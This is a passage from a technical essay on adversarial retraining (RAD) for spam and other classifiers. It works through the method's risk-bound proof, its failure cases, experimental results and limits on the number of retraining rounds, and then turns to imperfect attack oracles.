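2. For each malicious email xᵢ, L_N(β̄) contains the loss on the original and on every stored attack. The last round added nothing, so the attacker's reply to the final classifier, O(β̄, xᵢ), is among these emails. Now delete the terms for all the others. No term is negative, so the sum cannot rise. What remains is the loss on the benign emails, the loss on one attack per malicious email, and the penalty, which together make up the adversarial risk of β̄. So L_N(β̄) ≥ L_A(β̄; O).
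3. L*_A is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, so L_A(β̄; O) ≥ L*_A.

Put together, the three steps give

L*_A ≤ L_A(β̄; O) ≤ L_N(β̄) ≤ L_N(β).

Li and colleagues summarize this by saying that RAD minimizes an upper bound on optimal adversarial risk. That is true, but optimal adversarial risk is the risk of the best classifier in the class, which the defender may not have. Such a bound is also easy to find, because the adversarial risk of any classifier in the class, however bad, is an upper bound on the optimal risk.

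The middle of the chain, L_A(β̄; O) ≤ L_N(β̄), is more useful because it means that the adversarial risk of the classifier the defender gets is no higher than its augmented loss. If training ends with a low augmented loss, the attacker described by the oracle cannot do much damage on the training data.

The inequality gives a reason to expect the method to work. Ordinary training lowers the augmented loss without accounting for how the attacker will react, but when the loop stops, the adversarial risk is no greater than that loss. Li and Vorobeychik present the result as a conceptual explanation for the success of earlier retraining methods. A defender who only wants to know the final classifier's adversarial risk does not need the inequality, because the last round has already computed the attacker's reply for every malicious email, and adding up the losses on those replies gives the exact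 figure.

The inequality can fail before the loop stops. In the first round of the word-count example, a threshold of 5 has an augmented loss of 0 because it separates the two original emails, but its adversarial risk is 1 because the spammer can move to 4.

### Where the proof can fail

Step 2 deletes terms from a sum, so the loss must be nonnegative, as the 0/1 and hinge losses are. The 2016 paper applies the loss to the label and the 2018 paper applies it to the score, but this makes no difference to the proof.

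A linear loss, −y·f(x), does not qualify, because it is negative for correct answers. Suppose a spam email scores 3 and the spammer's modified version scores −1. Their linear losses are −3 and 1, so this email contributes −2 to the augmented loss but 1 to the adversarial risk. The negative loss on the original, which the spammer no longer sends, more than offsets the positive loss on the version they do send.

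Only step 1 depends on exact training. Suppose C = 10 in the word-count example and an inexact training algorithm returns a threshold of 0 in the first round. This filter blocks everything, so the oracle finds no attack and RAD stops without having stored one. The augmented data are therefore only the two original emails, and a threshold of 5 has a loss of 0 on them. But L*_A is 1, so the proposition, which covers every β, is false. The returned filter still satisfies the middle inequality, since its adversarial risk and its augmented loss are both 1.

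The defender can still rely on the middle inequality with neural networks, whose training rarely finds the exact minimum, and with naive Bayes, which estimates word frequencies and does not minimize this kind of loss. But with either learner, the defender cannot assume that the augmented loss is as low as it could be. Li and colleagues tested RAD with both.

The proof also assumes that the attacker has only one best reply, which Li and colleagues list among its limits. Suppose two emails get through the filter at the same cost, with scores of −1 and −3. If the oracle always returns the email that scores −1, the loop stores it and stops, and the augmented loss includes a hinge loss of 2. The attacker may instead send the other email, which has a hinge loss of 4. This tie would be harmless under the 0/1 loss, since both emails get through, but a tie between evading and giving up would matter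 under either loss. One fix is to have the oracle break every tie in favour of the email with the highest loss. The inequality then holds whichever of the equally good options the attacker chooses.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real attackers may find better attacks than an oracle that only approximates the best one. In that case, the adversarial risk in the bound is the risk from a weaker attacker than the one the defender faces.

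If a time limit cuts the loop short, the latest attacks may be missing from the data, and step 2 no longer works. The defender can fix this by calling the oracle once more and adding its outputs to the data without retraining. The current classifier's adversarial risk is then at most its loss on the enlarged data. This loss may be high because the classifier has not been retrained to reduce it.

### Why the loop has to keep everything

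Adding attacks changes the balance of the training data. If retraining adds ten variants of each of 100 spam emails, the classifier trains on 1,100 malicious emails, while the number of legitimate emails stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik warn in a footnote that correcting this by either removing some of the attacks or giving them less weight destroys the guarantee, and the reason is clear from the proof.

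Suppose the data is reweighted so that each of an email's ten versions has a weight of 1/10, and the filter blocks nine of them. The spammer sends the tenth, which gets through. It adds 1 to the adversarial risk but only 0.1 to the reweighted training loss. Step 2 requires the spammer's current choice to count in full, so every version needs a weight of at least 1.

The same problem arises when software minimizes the average loss per email instead of the sum. The best classifier stays the same if the penalty shrinks in the same proportion. But the average falls as the data fill up with attacks that the filter blocks, so the defender has to multiply it by the number of emails to get a bound.

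Deleting attacks breaks the same step in another way. Suppose C = 6 in the word-count example and the defender discards the email with a count of 4 once the threshold has fallen to 2. The next round returns the threshold to 5, and the spammer moves to 4 again. If the loop keeps a record of every attack it has seen, it stops, because this attack is already on record. The final filter then has an adversarial risk of 1 but an augmented loss of 0, because the attack is no longer in the data. If the loop keeps no such record, it adds the attack again and the cycle repeats.

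Even removing duplicate attacks can invalidate the upper bound. Suppose there are two legitimate emails with a count of 0, two spam emails with a count of 10, and a budget of 10. Any filter that passes an email with a count of 0 lets both spammers through, and any filter that blocks it loses both legitimate emails, so L*_A is 2 under the 0/1 loss. Both spammers end up at 0. If the defender stores that attack only once, a threshold of 0.5 makes just one error on the augmented data, so the supposed upper bound is 1, which is less than L*_A. The formula for the augmented loss in the 2018 paper can lead to this mistake because it merges the sets Nᵢ into a single set N, whereas the proof counts each spammer's attacks separately.

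A defender can safely restore the balance by duplicating legitimate emails. The duplicates add only nonnegative terms, so the augmented loss stays above the adversarial risk, though the gap may grow.

Most adversarial training of neural networks differs from RAD. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, does not keep a growing collection of attacks or check at the end that the collection is complete. Li and Vorobeychik point out that such methods lose the guarantee, particularly when attack inputs replace the originals, as in a 2017 method by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio.

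They add that RAD combines well with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. After each attack search, the learner only has to adjust the weights for the newly added emails. This saves time, but adjusting to new attacks can undo what the network learned from old ones, so the result may not minimize the augmented loss. As with any inexact training, the middle inequality still holds if the loop stops properly.

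### How loose the bound can be

The augmented loss counts every stored variant of a spam email, although the spammer sends only one. If the loop has stored ten variants and the filter lets them all through, then under the 0/1 loss they add 10 to the augmented loss but only 1 to the adversarial risk.

This can lead RAD to choose a bad filter. Suppose earlier rounds have stored those ten variants, and training has to choose between two filters. Filter A passes all ten and makes no other errors, so its augmented loss is 10. Filter B blocks all ten, along with nine legitimate emails, so its augmented loss is 9. Training selects B, the oracle finds no attack on it, and RAD stops. But the adversarial risk of B is 9, while that of A is 1.

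For worst-case attackers there is a limit to how bad the choice can be. Assume that the oracle always returns the permitted email with the highest loss, and let k be the largest number of versions of any one email in the augmented data, counting the original. Let β* be the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. Every stored version of xᵢ is an email that the attacker is allowed to send, so under β* none of them can have a higher loss than the attacker's reply. The k versions together therefore contribute at most k times as much as that reply, and L_N(β*) ≤ k·L*_A. With exact training, it follows that

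L_A(β̄; O) ≤ L_N(β̄) ≤ L_N(β*) ≤ k·L*_A.

In the two-filter example, k is 11 and RAD's choice is nine times worse than the alternative, so the factor is not just an artefact of the proof.

RAD adds at most one version of each email per round and none in the last, so k cannot exceed the number of rounds. RAD took 5 to 20 rounds in the experiments, which would limit the factor to 20. This guarantee is loose, but it implies that if some classifier has an adversarial risk of exactly zero, the classifier that RAD returns has zero risk too. This case hardly ever arises with a positive penalty on the weights, since the penalty is part of the risk.

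The factor does not apply to attackers with their own goals when the loss depends on the score. An email the spammer sent in reply to an early filter may have a very high hinge loss under β*, and the augmented loss includes it even though the spammer would never send it in reply to β*.

A filter that labels every email malicious lets no spam through. Ignoring the penalty, its adversarial risk under the 0/1 loss is therefore the number of legitimate training emails. A defender can use this filter without any training, so a bound at or above that number gives no information about L*_A.

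If the filter that blocks every email is in the hypothesis class, exact training cannot end with a higher augmented loss than that filter has, because the filter labels every added attack correctly. But training can end with that filter itself, since blocking everything may minimize the loss when there are few legitimate emails and many stored attacks that resemble them. Inexact training can end with an even higher loss. Even if no attack succeeds, it is therefore worth checking how much legitimate email the final filter blocks.

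### Comparison with SMA

The theory allows RAD to fall well short of the best filter, so how close it comes in practice has to be tested. Li and colleagues compared it with SMA, which tries to minimize adversarial risk directly. They used the Enron email collection and only 30 yes-or-no features, about the most that SMA can handle. They measured running time and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). F1 is high only when both are high, so blocking everything does not help much when most email is legitimate.

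RAD did nearly as well as SMA and scaled far better. The 2016 paper describes its performance as "nearly indistinguishable from optimal", and the 2018 paper says it performs nearly as well as the mixed-integer program. "Optimal" overstates the result, because SMA is itself approximate and the true optimum may be better than both.

The result also comes from small problems. With 30 features, a spammer has relatively few ways to rewrite an email, and the loop may have few variants of each email to store. With thousands of features, the augmented loss could differ more from the adversarial risk. No one could run SMA at that size to measure how much worse RAD's filter was than SMA's.

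### Thousands of features

For larger problems, Li and colleagues compared each learning algorithm with a retrained version of itself. On the Enron emails, they used 2,000 word features and four algorithms: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and a three-layer neural network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the features were the 784 pixels of each image. The attacker followed the trade-off model, in which a parameter λ sets how much the attacker cares about the cost of changes, so an attacker with a smaller λ is willing to change more.

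Without retraining, the attacks badly damaged every classifier. With RAD, all of them became much more robust, and the researchers describe the retrained classifiers as nearly insensitive to attack. The pattern held across datasets, algorithms and values of λ. The weakest algorithm depended on the type of data. On images, the neural networks were harder to evade than logistic regression, but on word features the three-layer network was less robust than the other three algorithms.

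These tests used the same kind of attack in training and evaluation, so they show only that RAD works against the kind of attacker it was trained to resist. The bound is limited to that attacker too. This protection may not extend to other attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues had already found that their retrained trees became easier to evade with other kinds of change.

When λ was small, the attacks on neural networks changed MNIST digits until they no longer looked anything like the originals. The trade-off model has no fixed perturbation set, so an attacker who is penalized only lightly for changing an image can alter it beyond recognition. RAD then adds the image to the training data with its original label, and the retrained classifier may be learning to label images as digits that no person would see in them.

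Li and colleagues ran into a similar case when they extended RAD to more than two classes. In this simple extension, the defender names a set of malicious classes and a set of target classes, and the oracle looks for the smallest change that gets any malicious input classified as any target class. In their test, the attacker altered images of 1 and 4 to be classified as 2 or 7. The retrained SVM and neural network both had near-perfect accuracy under attack, with the largest gains when λ was small. Before retraining, a 1 had to look almost like a 2 to fool the SVM, whereas much smaller changes fooled the neural network. A 1 that looks almost like a 2 is a successful attack only in a technical sense, since the classifier would be right to label it a 2 if it changed slightly more.

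The attack search is slow when there are many malicious emails, because the loop runs it once per email in every round. Li and colleagues shortened the running time by grouping the malicious emails into clusters and attacking only from the centre of each, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. But this weakens the guarantee. When the loop stops, the data contain the attacker's replies for the cluster centres and may lack those for individual emails, so Step 2 of the proof applies only to the centres. A defender can restore the bound by running the attack search once from every original email at the end, and continuing the loop if it finds a reply that isn't already in the data.

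The method also has uses beyond email and images. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) used a variant of the loop to harden detectors of malicious PDF files.

### Accuracy without an attacker

When Li and colleagues tested the classifiers retrained with RAD on data without attacks, none was significantly worse than the ordinary version and some were better. Retraining could have made a filter block too much ordinary email, because RAD keeps adding malicious examples, many of them close to legitimate ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra malicious examples help the classifier to generalize, and note that Kantchelian and colleagues had observed the same thing.

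In the word-count example, a spammer with a budget of 6 can reach any count of 4 or more, so a filter that stops every attack within that budget has to block all emails in that range. It can do this without blocking legitimate email only if no legitimate email contains that many suspicious words. If some do, the filter must either block them or let some spam through, however it is trained.

Retraining can also block more than necessary. In the example, a threshold of 4 would have been enough, but the midway rule set it at 2. A new legitimate email with a count of 3 would pass the first filter but not the second, even though the spammer could not have imitated it. The training data contain no such email, so neither the augmented loss nor the adversarial risk reflects this error.

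The Enron emails are an easy case in this respect. Most algorithms reached very high accuracy on them with the full list of words, which suggests that spam and legitimate email are far enough apart to leave the filter room to move its boundary. Malware seems harder. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) put seven Android malware detectors through 15 rounds of adversarial training, then measured their F1 scores on unaltered apps from the first month after the training period. The mean fell from 80.4 to 74.8 when the training attacks came from a learned attack strategy, and to 77.3 when they came from a search that treated each app separately.

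The detectors behind these averages differed widely. The score of SecSVM, a linear model designed to resist evasion, fell from 78.7 to 60.8 with the learned strategy. DeepDrebin, a deep neural network, improved slightly with both kinds of attack. The scores before retraining, mostly around 80, suggest that malicious and harmless apps overlap in the features these detectors use. That would leave less room to move the boundary, though it does not explain why retraining affected the detectors so differently.

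*RoMA* (2025), a paper on tracing malware to its makers, also cites findings that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean samples, but its own method improved both accuracy and robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) say that researchers have not sufficiently explored how well adversarial training can strengthen a malware classifier's weak areas while keeping its performance on clean data high. The bound cannot help answer that question because it adds errors on legitimate email and successful attacks into one total. A defender who considers one kind of error worse has to weight the two accordingly before training. The proof still holds if the adversarial risk uses the same weights.

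## How many rounds retraining needs

RAD's bound on adversarial risk applies only after the retraining loop stops. RAD can fall short of the best classifier by a factor of k, which can grow with the number of rounds.

If each email has finitely many variants, RAD eventually runs out of new ones to add. With m malicious emails and at most |U| variants of each, it needs at most m·|U| + 1 rounds. This limit is weak because a spammer who can add or remove up to five words from a list of 2,000 has about 266 trillion variants of each email to choose from.

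### The gap between spam and legitimate email

With continuous features there can be infinitely many variants, so the counting argument no longer works. Suppose the count of suspicious words in the earlier example can be any number from 0 to 10, including fractions, and an email exactly at the threshold gets through. Training still puts the threshold midway between the legitimate email at 0 and the known spam with the lowest count, which is initially 10.

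The first threshold is 5. If the budget C is at least 5, the spammer moves to 5, RAD stores that email as spam, and the threshold drops to 2.5. Each successful attack halves the threshold, so in round t it is 10/2ᵗ. Reaching it costs the spammer 10 − 10/2ᵗ, which is within the budget as long as

t ≤ log₂(10/(10 − C)).

The number of successful attacks is this logarithm rounded down, which is 1 for C = 6, 3 for C = 9 and 9 for C = 9.99. One more round follows, in which the attack fails and the loop stops. At C = 10 the logarithm is infinite. The spammer can then reach every positive threshold, so the loop never ends.

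The spammer can choose from infinitely many variants for any positive budget C, but retraining still ends quickly unless C is extremely close to 10. The number of rounds depends on the gap of 10 − C between the legitimate email and the closest email the spammer can send.

The number of rounds also depends on how the attacker and the learning algorithm make their choices. A spammer with a budget of 9.99 who always removes as many suspicious words as possible goes straight to 0.01, and the loop needs only that one counterexample. If training instead puts the threshold just 0.1 below the lowest known spam, the filter fits the training data as well as the midway one does, but a spammer with a budget of 6 can evade 60 such filters in a row instead of one.

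Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, proved that such slow progress can be unavoidable if the defender can assume only that the learning algorithm fits its training data. For any retraining method, they constructed a case in which it must call the attack oracle at least as many times as an input has variants. The learning algorithm in their construction has a VC dimension of only 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A low value is enough for ordinary learning, but it does not limit the number of retraining rounds.

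### A limit from the margin

The midway rule is the simplest case of hard-margin training, which picks the linear classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training input. Hard-margin training has a limit on the number of rounds that holds with any number of features.

The derivation covers classifiers of the form sgn(w·x), whose boundary passes through the origin. (Adding a constant feature equal to 1 allows for a threshold.) Hard-margin training finds the shortest vector w such that y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. The derivation assumes that every allowed variant, including the original inputs, has length at most R, and that some unit vector u satisfies y·(u·z) ≥ γ for every allowed variant z, where γ > 0 is the margin.

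Suppose the current solution w misclassifies a variant z, so that y·(w·z) ≤ 0, and retraining with z gives a new solution w′.

1. The new solution satisfies y·(w′·z) ≥ 1, so y·((w′ − w)·z) ≥ 1. Since z has a length of at most R, the vector w′ − w has a length of at least 1/R.
2. The new solution also satisfies all the old constraints, and w is the shortest vector that does. If w·(w′ − w) were negative, a small step from w towards w′ would give a shorter vector that still satisfied them. So w·(w′ − w) ≥ 0, and therefore ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + 2w·(w′ − w) + ‖w′ − w‖² ≥ ‖w‖² + 1/R².
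3. The vector u/γ satisfies every constraint that can ever arise, and its squared length is 1/γ². Training picks the shortest solution, so ‖w‖² never exceeds 1/γ².

Each counterexample raises the squared length by at least 1/R², and the squared length cannot exceed 1/γ², so there can be at most R²/γ² counterexamples, however many variants or features there are. If RAD adds several counterexamples before it retrains, the limit applies to the number of rounds in which it adds any.

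For R = 10 and a margin of γ = 1, the limit is 100 rounds. With a margin of 0.1, it rises to 10,000. With yes-or-no features, the squared length of an email's feature vector is the number of listed words in the email, so R = 10 covers emails with up to 100 listed words.

In the worst case the formula is almost exact. In one example, there are 100 features and a spam email has 100 variants, counting the original. Variant i has the value 10 in feature i and 0 everywhere else. A weight of 0.1 on every feature gives a vector of length 1 that scores each variant 1, so again R = 10 and γ = 1. After training on some of the variants, the classifier has a weight of 0.1 on their features and 0 on the others. Every remaining variant scores 0, which counts as a mistake, so the attacker can make the loop go through the other 99 one at a time.

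In the word-count example, by contrast, the formula is very loose. With a constant feature, hard-margin training gives exactly the midway threshold. The formula then allows 126 counterexamples for C = 6, when only one occurs, and about four million for C = 9.99, when only nine occur.

The derivation requires exact hard-margin training and a linear classifier that classifies every variant correctly. It does not cover neural networks or naive Bayes. It also excludes linear filters that tolerate some training errors, because they can keep misclassifying an attack already in the training data. So it cannot fully account for the 5 to 20 rounds that Li and colleagues observed.

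### The Littlestone dimension

For a general class of classifiers, the Littlestone dimension replaces R²/γ². It is defined by a game in which an opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the opponent then announces the true one. The opponent can choose the labels during the game, provided that some classifier in the class agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner.

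For example, suppose there are four filters, which block emails with at least 1, 2, 3 or 4 suspicious words respectively. The opponent begins with an email that contains two. If the learner predicts "benign", the opponent announces "malicious", which leaves thresholds 1 and 2, and then presents an email with one suspicious word. If the learner predicts "malicious", the opponent announces "benign", which leaves 3 and 4, and then presents an email with three. Either way, the opponent can contradict the learner again. Only one filter then remains, so the learner cannot make a third mistake, and the dimension is 2.

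The opponent's questions form a tree with two levels, and each of its four paths fits one of the four filters. A tree is called a Littlestone tree if every path fits some classifier in the class, and the Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. For a finite class, this dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining classifiers eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

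Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the best possible mistake bound. For each input, it predicts the label that would leave the set of remaining classifiers with the higher Littlestone dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining classifiers by at least one. If the sets left by both labels still had the full dimension D, joining their two trees under the new input would make a tree of depth D + 1, which is deeper than the definition of D allows.

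### CycleRobust

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, used such a learner in a retraining loop that they called CycleRobust. The loop needs a perfect attack oracle and an online learner, one that takes examples one at a time and here changes its classifier only after a mistake. It works as follows:

1. Start with the learner's initial classifier.
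2. Take the training examples in turn, and ask the oracle to attack the current classifier on each one.
3. If the oracle returns a misclassified variant, give it to the learner with its true label, and go on to the next example with the updated classifier.
4. At the end of the pass, return the classifier if the oracle found no attack on any example. Otherwise begin another pass.

Unlike RAD, CycleRobust updates the classifier after every counterexample, and it also attacks the benign examples.

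The number of oracle calls is bounded if the training data are robustly realizable, meaning that some classifier in the hypothesis class H correctly labels every variant of every example. This classifier also labels every counterexample correctly, so the counterexamples form a legal sequence in Littlestone's game. The learner mislabels each one, and an optimal learner makes at most lit(H) mistakes, where lit(H) is the Littlestone dimension of H. Every pass over the training data except the last finds at least one counterexample, so there are at most lit(H) + 1 passes. Each pass makes m calls for m training examples, for a total of at most m·(lit(H) + 1). Montasser and colleagues give the bound as m·lit(H), which leaves out the final pass that confirms the result.

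When the loop stops, no attack works on any training example. The guarantee also extends to new inputs. With a training sample of size

m = O((lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε),

the robust risk is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The reason is that at most lit(H) of the training examples determine the final classifier, so the rest can serve as a test.

In a simple example, the correct filter lets an email through only if it contains at least one word from a secret list of trusted words, and spammers cannot use any word on that list. The learner starts with its own list, which contains all 2,000 words in its vocabulary. Whenever a spam email gets through, the learner removes all of that email's words from its list. Each such mistake removes at least one word, so the learner can make at most 2,000 mistakes, although there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible emails.

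With the constants in the proof, CycleRobust needs about 115,000 training emails and up to 230 million oracle calls to bring the robust risk of this filter down to 5% with 95% probability. The 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues has a simpler loop that goes through the examples only once. It needs at most (2M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples and the same number of calls, where M is the largest number of mistakes the learner can make. For the trusted-word filter, that comes to about 850,000 of each. The single pass uses fewer calls but more data, and its final classifier may still be open to attack on some training examples.

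The 2021 paper also describes a method that takes a vote among several retrained classifiers. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC and dual VC dimensions instead of lit(H), but the number of oracle calls can grow exponentially with those dimensions. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* aims to reduce the number of both examples and oracle calls.

### How few calls could be enough

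Some dependence on the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable if the defender can learn about the perturbation sets only from the oracle. To prove this, Montasser and colleagues place inputs in a row, with two oppositely labeled training examples at the ends. Inputs up to a hidden position are variants of the left example, and the rest are variants of the right one. The defender knows both examples and the whole distribution, but has to query the oracle to find the position. The oracle always returns the misclassified variant closest to the example under attack, so the defender learns from each answer only whether the hidden position lies beyond a certain point.

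The threshold dimension Tdim(H) is the length of the longest sequence of points that classifiers in H can split in two at every position. Theorem 5 in the paper states that for any class H there is a distribution on which every learner needs at least ½·log₂(Tdim(H) − 1) oracle calls for some perturbation set. This holds even if some classifier in H has zero robust risk.

Two corollaries express this in terms of the Littlestone dimension, lit(H). Tdim(H) is at least log₂ lit(H), rounded down, so every class needs on the order of log log lit(H) calls (Corollary 6). A class of n thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of about log₂ n and a constant VC dimension, and it needs on the order of lit(H) calls (Corollary 7).

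For most classes, there is a wide gap between this lower limit and the number of calls CycleRobust needs. For the trusted-word filter, lit(H) is 2,000, and Tdim(H) is about the same because a filter in the class can split a row of 2,000 one-word emails at any position by trusting only the words up to that point. Yet Theorem 5 shows only that at least six calls are necessary. The paper leaves open whether every class needs on the order of lit(H) calls. But if lit(H) is infinite, the lower limit is also infinite, and no number of calls is enough for every perturbation set.

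### Half-spaces and finite precision

In Littlestone's game, the opponent can force a learner of half-spaces with real-valued weights to make mistakes forever, even with a single feature. The opponent presents a feature value in the middle of the thresholds that are still possible and contradicts the learner's prediction. Infinitely many thresholds remain after every answer, so the opponent can always do this again. The retraining loop with C = 10 runs forever for the same reason.

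A margin prevents this because it restricts what the opponent can present. If spam and legitimate email are always at least a distance g apart on the scale from 0 to 10, a learner that uses the midpoint makes at most about log₂(10/g) mistakes. With many features, the perceptron can serve as the online learner. It adds each misclassified input to its weights or subtracts it from them, and makes at most R²/γ² mistakes on data with margin γ. CycleRobust with a perceptron therefore has the same limit on counterexamples as hard-margin retraining, but doesn't have to solve an optimization problem after each one.

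Computers also store weights with finite precision, which makes the class finite. A filter with 2,000 weights and a threshold, each stored in 32 bits, is one of at most 2⁶⁴⁰³² possible filters, so the Littlestone dimension cannot exceed 64,032. The majority rule would make at most that many mistakes, but it would have to run every remaining filter on every email. Montasser and colleagues point to an efficient alternative, published in 2020 by Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro, that learns robust half-spaces by the ellipsoid method. The number of oracle calls it needs depends on the number of bits.

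### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Standard Optimal Algorithm requires the learner to compute Littlestone dimensions, which is rarely practical. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) studies learners that can access the hypothesis class only through an oracle, such as an ordinary training routine, and counts both their mistakes and their oracle calls.

An optimal learner may also have to use classifiers from outside the class. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) discuss an example that amounts to a class of filters that each let exactly one of n possible messages through. The Littlestone dimension is 1, because a learner that starts by blocking everything makes only one mistake. But if every filter the learner uses has to let one message through, the spammer can send that message each time and succeed n − 1 times.

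A learner can provably stay within a finite class and still finish in an expected number of rounds proportional to the Littlestone dimension, provided that the counterexamples are symmetric. Counterexamples are symmetric if swapping the current classifier and the correct one would leave the returned input, or the distribution it is drawn from, unchanged. For example, suppose every filter in a class lets exactly one message through. If the current filter lets message 3 through and the correct one lets message 8 through, they disagree only about these two messages. A counterexample chosen uniformly at random is therefore message 8 half the time, which identifies the correct filter.

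Evasion attacks are not symmetric, because spammers reveal the spam that gets through but never the legitimate email that the filter blocks. The theorem therefore does not cover RAD, but it suggests that reports of wrongly blocked email could considerably reduce the number of retraining rounds.

Knowing the perturbation sets can also help, because a learner that knows U(x) can discard every classifier that is wrong about any variant of x, whereas CycleRobust learns the label of one variant at a time. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, defined a version of the Littlestone dimension for learners that know the perturbation sets and see the original input after each prediction. In the trees that define this dimension, each node holds two inputs that have a variant in common, and a classifier fits a path only if it is right about all the variants of the inputs along it. The dimension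 equals the smallest mistake bound that any such learner can guarantee.

The new dimension can be much smaller than the ordinary one. For real-valued thresholds on a count from 0 to 10, the ordinary dimension is infinite. If every email, legitimate or not, can move by 5 in either direction, the new dimension is 1. No threshold can correctly classify every variant of both a legitimate email and a spam email, so all the emails must have the same label, and one mistake is enough to learn it.

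### The same loop in robust optimization

Engineers use a similar loop to find the best design x that works under every disturbance u in a given set, meaning that f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every such u. The method in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) alternates between finding the best x for a finite list of disturbances and adding the worst disturbance for that x to the list. Hard-margin retraining fits this description, with the weights w as the design, the variants z as the disturbances and 1 − y·(w·z) ≤ 0 as the constraint.

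Mutapcic and Boyd proved that their method converges to a robust optimum if the worst-case search is exact. To bound the number of rounds, suppose the method stops once no disturbance pushes f above ε, and moving a design x by a distance s changes f by at most G·s. When a design fails this test, every later design satisfies the constraint that the failed one broke, so every later design is at least ε/G away from the failed one. If all the designs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius D, there are at most (1 + 2DG/ε)ⁿ of them.

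With DG/ε = 10, that is 441 designs for n = 2 and a 40-digit number for n = 30. Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) likewise warn in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* that the running time can be exponential in the dimension, though they call the method's practical performance impressive. The margin derivation avoids this growth because it also uses the objective. Each new constraint makes the shortest solution longer, and its length is bounded above.

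Ben-Tal and colleagues removed the direct dependence on the dimension without keeping a list. In each round, their basic method shifts the disturbances slightly in the direction that hurts the last solution, then solves the ordinary problem for these disturbances alone. It returns the average of all the solutions. After about G²D²/ε² rounds, no disturbance can push f above 2ε for this average, where D is the diameter of the set of disturbances and G is the fastest rate at which f can change with u. This guarantee requires the set to be convex, and f to be convex in x and concave in u.

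For a linear classifier, G is the length of w, which need not exceed 1/γ. An ε of 0.4 is small enough, because every variant then has y·(w·z) ≥ 0.2 and is labelled correctly. With γ = 1 and D = 10, this takes 625 rounds, compared with 100 in the margin example, but each round trains on a dataset of the original size, whereas RAD's dataset keeps growing. The averaging is essential because without it, a loop that trains only on the latest attacks can cycle. Averaging works for linear classifiers because f is convex in their weights, which is not true of neural networks.

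Emails made of whole words do not form a convex set. For nonconvex sets like this one, Ben-Tal and colleagues have a version that uses an attack search and needs f to be linear in u, as it is for linear classifiers. The search attacks the sum of all earlier weight vectors plus random noise, instead of the latest classifier. The number of rounds is on the order of (DG + F)·F/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where F is the largest absolute value of f and the definitions of D and G use a different norm.

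All these methods solve a complete optimization problem in every round. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) points out that this can take too much computation to be practical, and instead uses steps that need only gradients and take much less computation.

The methods also differ in how accurate the attack search has to be. Mutapcic and Boyd report that an approximate search seems to work very well in practice, but their convergence proof needs an exact one. Ben-Tal and colleagues' version for non-convex sets needs a search that comes within ε of the worst disturbance, and it guarantees with high probability that no disturbance can push f above 4ε.

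## When the attack search is imperfect

RAD's guarantee covers the attacks that its oracle finds, but a real spammer may find others, and these missed attacks break the bound on adversarial risk. The oracle can also return attacks that no spammer would carry out, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

The filter that counts suspicious words illustrates both errors. The legitimate email has a count of 0 and the spam has a count of 10. If the spammer can remove all ten words, every filter has an adversarial risk of at least 1. But suppose the oracle only searches attacks that remove up to five words. None of these attacks gets the spam past the first threshold of 5, so RAD stops with an augmented loss of 0, which is below the lowest risk any filter can achieve.

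Now suppose the oracle allows ten removals, but the real spammer can make only six. RAD ends with an augmented loss of 1, and the real adversarial risk is no higher. That risk is 0 if the final threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0, the risk is 1, because the filter blocks the legitimate email to stop an attack the spammer cannot make. A threshold of 2 would have avoided all errors.

When the loop stops, L_A(β̄; O′) ≤ L_N(β̄), where O′ is the oracle used in training. The same bound applies to the real attacker if the replies from O′ always cause at least as much loss as the real attacker's. Many methods for computing certificates overstate the attacker's options for this reason.

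The oracle of Li and colleagues can err in two ways. Its relaxed objective Q sometimes produces attacks that the true attacker would reject, but these do not affect the validity of the bound. Its coordinate-greedy search, which changes one feature at a time, can miss attacks, and this could make the bound invalid.

### Random restarts

Li and colleagues run the search from L random starting points to make misses rarer, and write p_L for the probability that all L runs fail to find the minimum of Q. If a single run succeeds with probability q, then p_L = (1 − q)ᴸ. For example, with q = 0.1, 44 runs bring p_L below 0.01.

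As L grows, p_L tends to zero if there are finitely many possible inputs, or if the starting points that lead to the best attack make up a positive share of the feature space. But that share can be tiny. Suppose the search succeeds only if the starting email already contains 20 particular words, and a random start contains each word independently with probability ½. The search then needs about a million runs on average to find the attack.

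Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that convergence can be exponentially slow, so they measured p_L in experiments. It fell to almost zero after relatively few restarts for several learning algorithms and both binary and continuous features.

### The extra term in the bound

Proposition 4.2 in the 2016 paper, which became Proposition 6.2 in the journal version, adds a term for missed attacks. Let B be the number of malicious training emails, and let L*_{A,01} be the lowest adversarial risk under the 0/1 loss. If RAD stops, then with probability at least 1 − p,

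L*_{A,01} ≤ L_N(β) + δ(p) for every β, where

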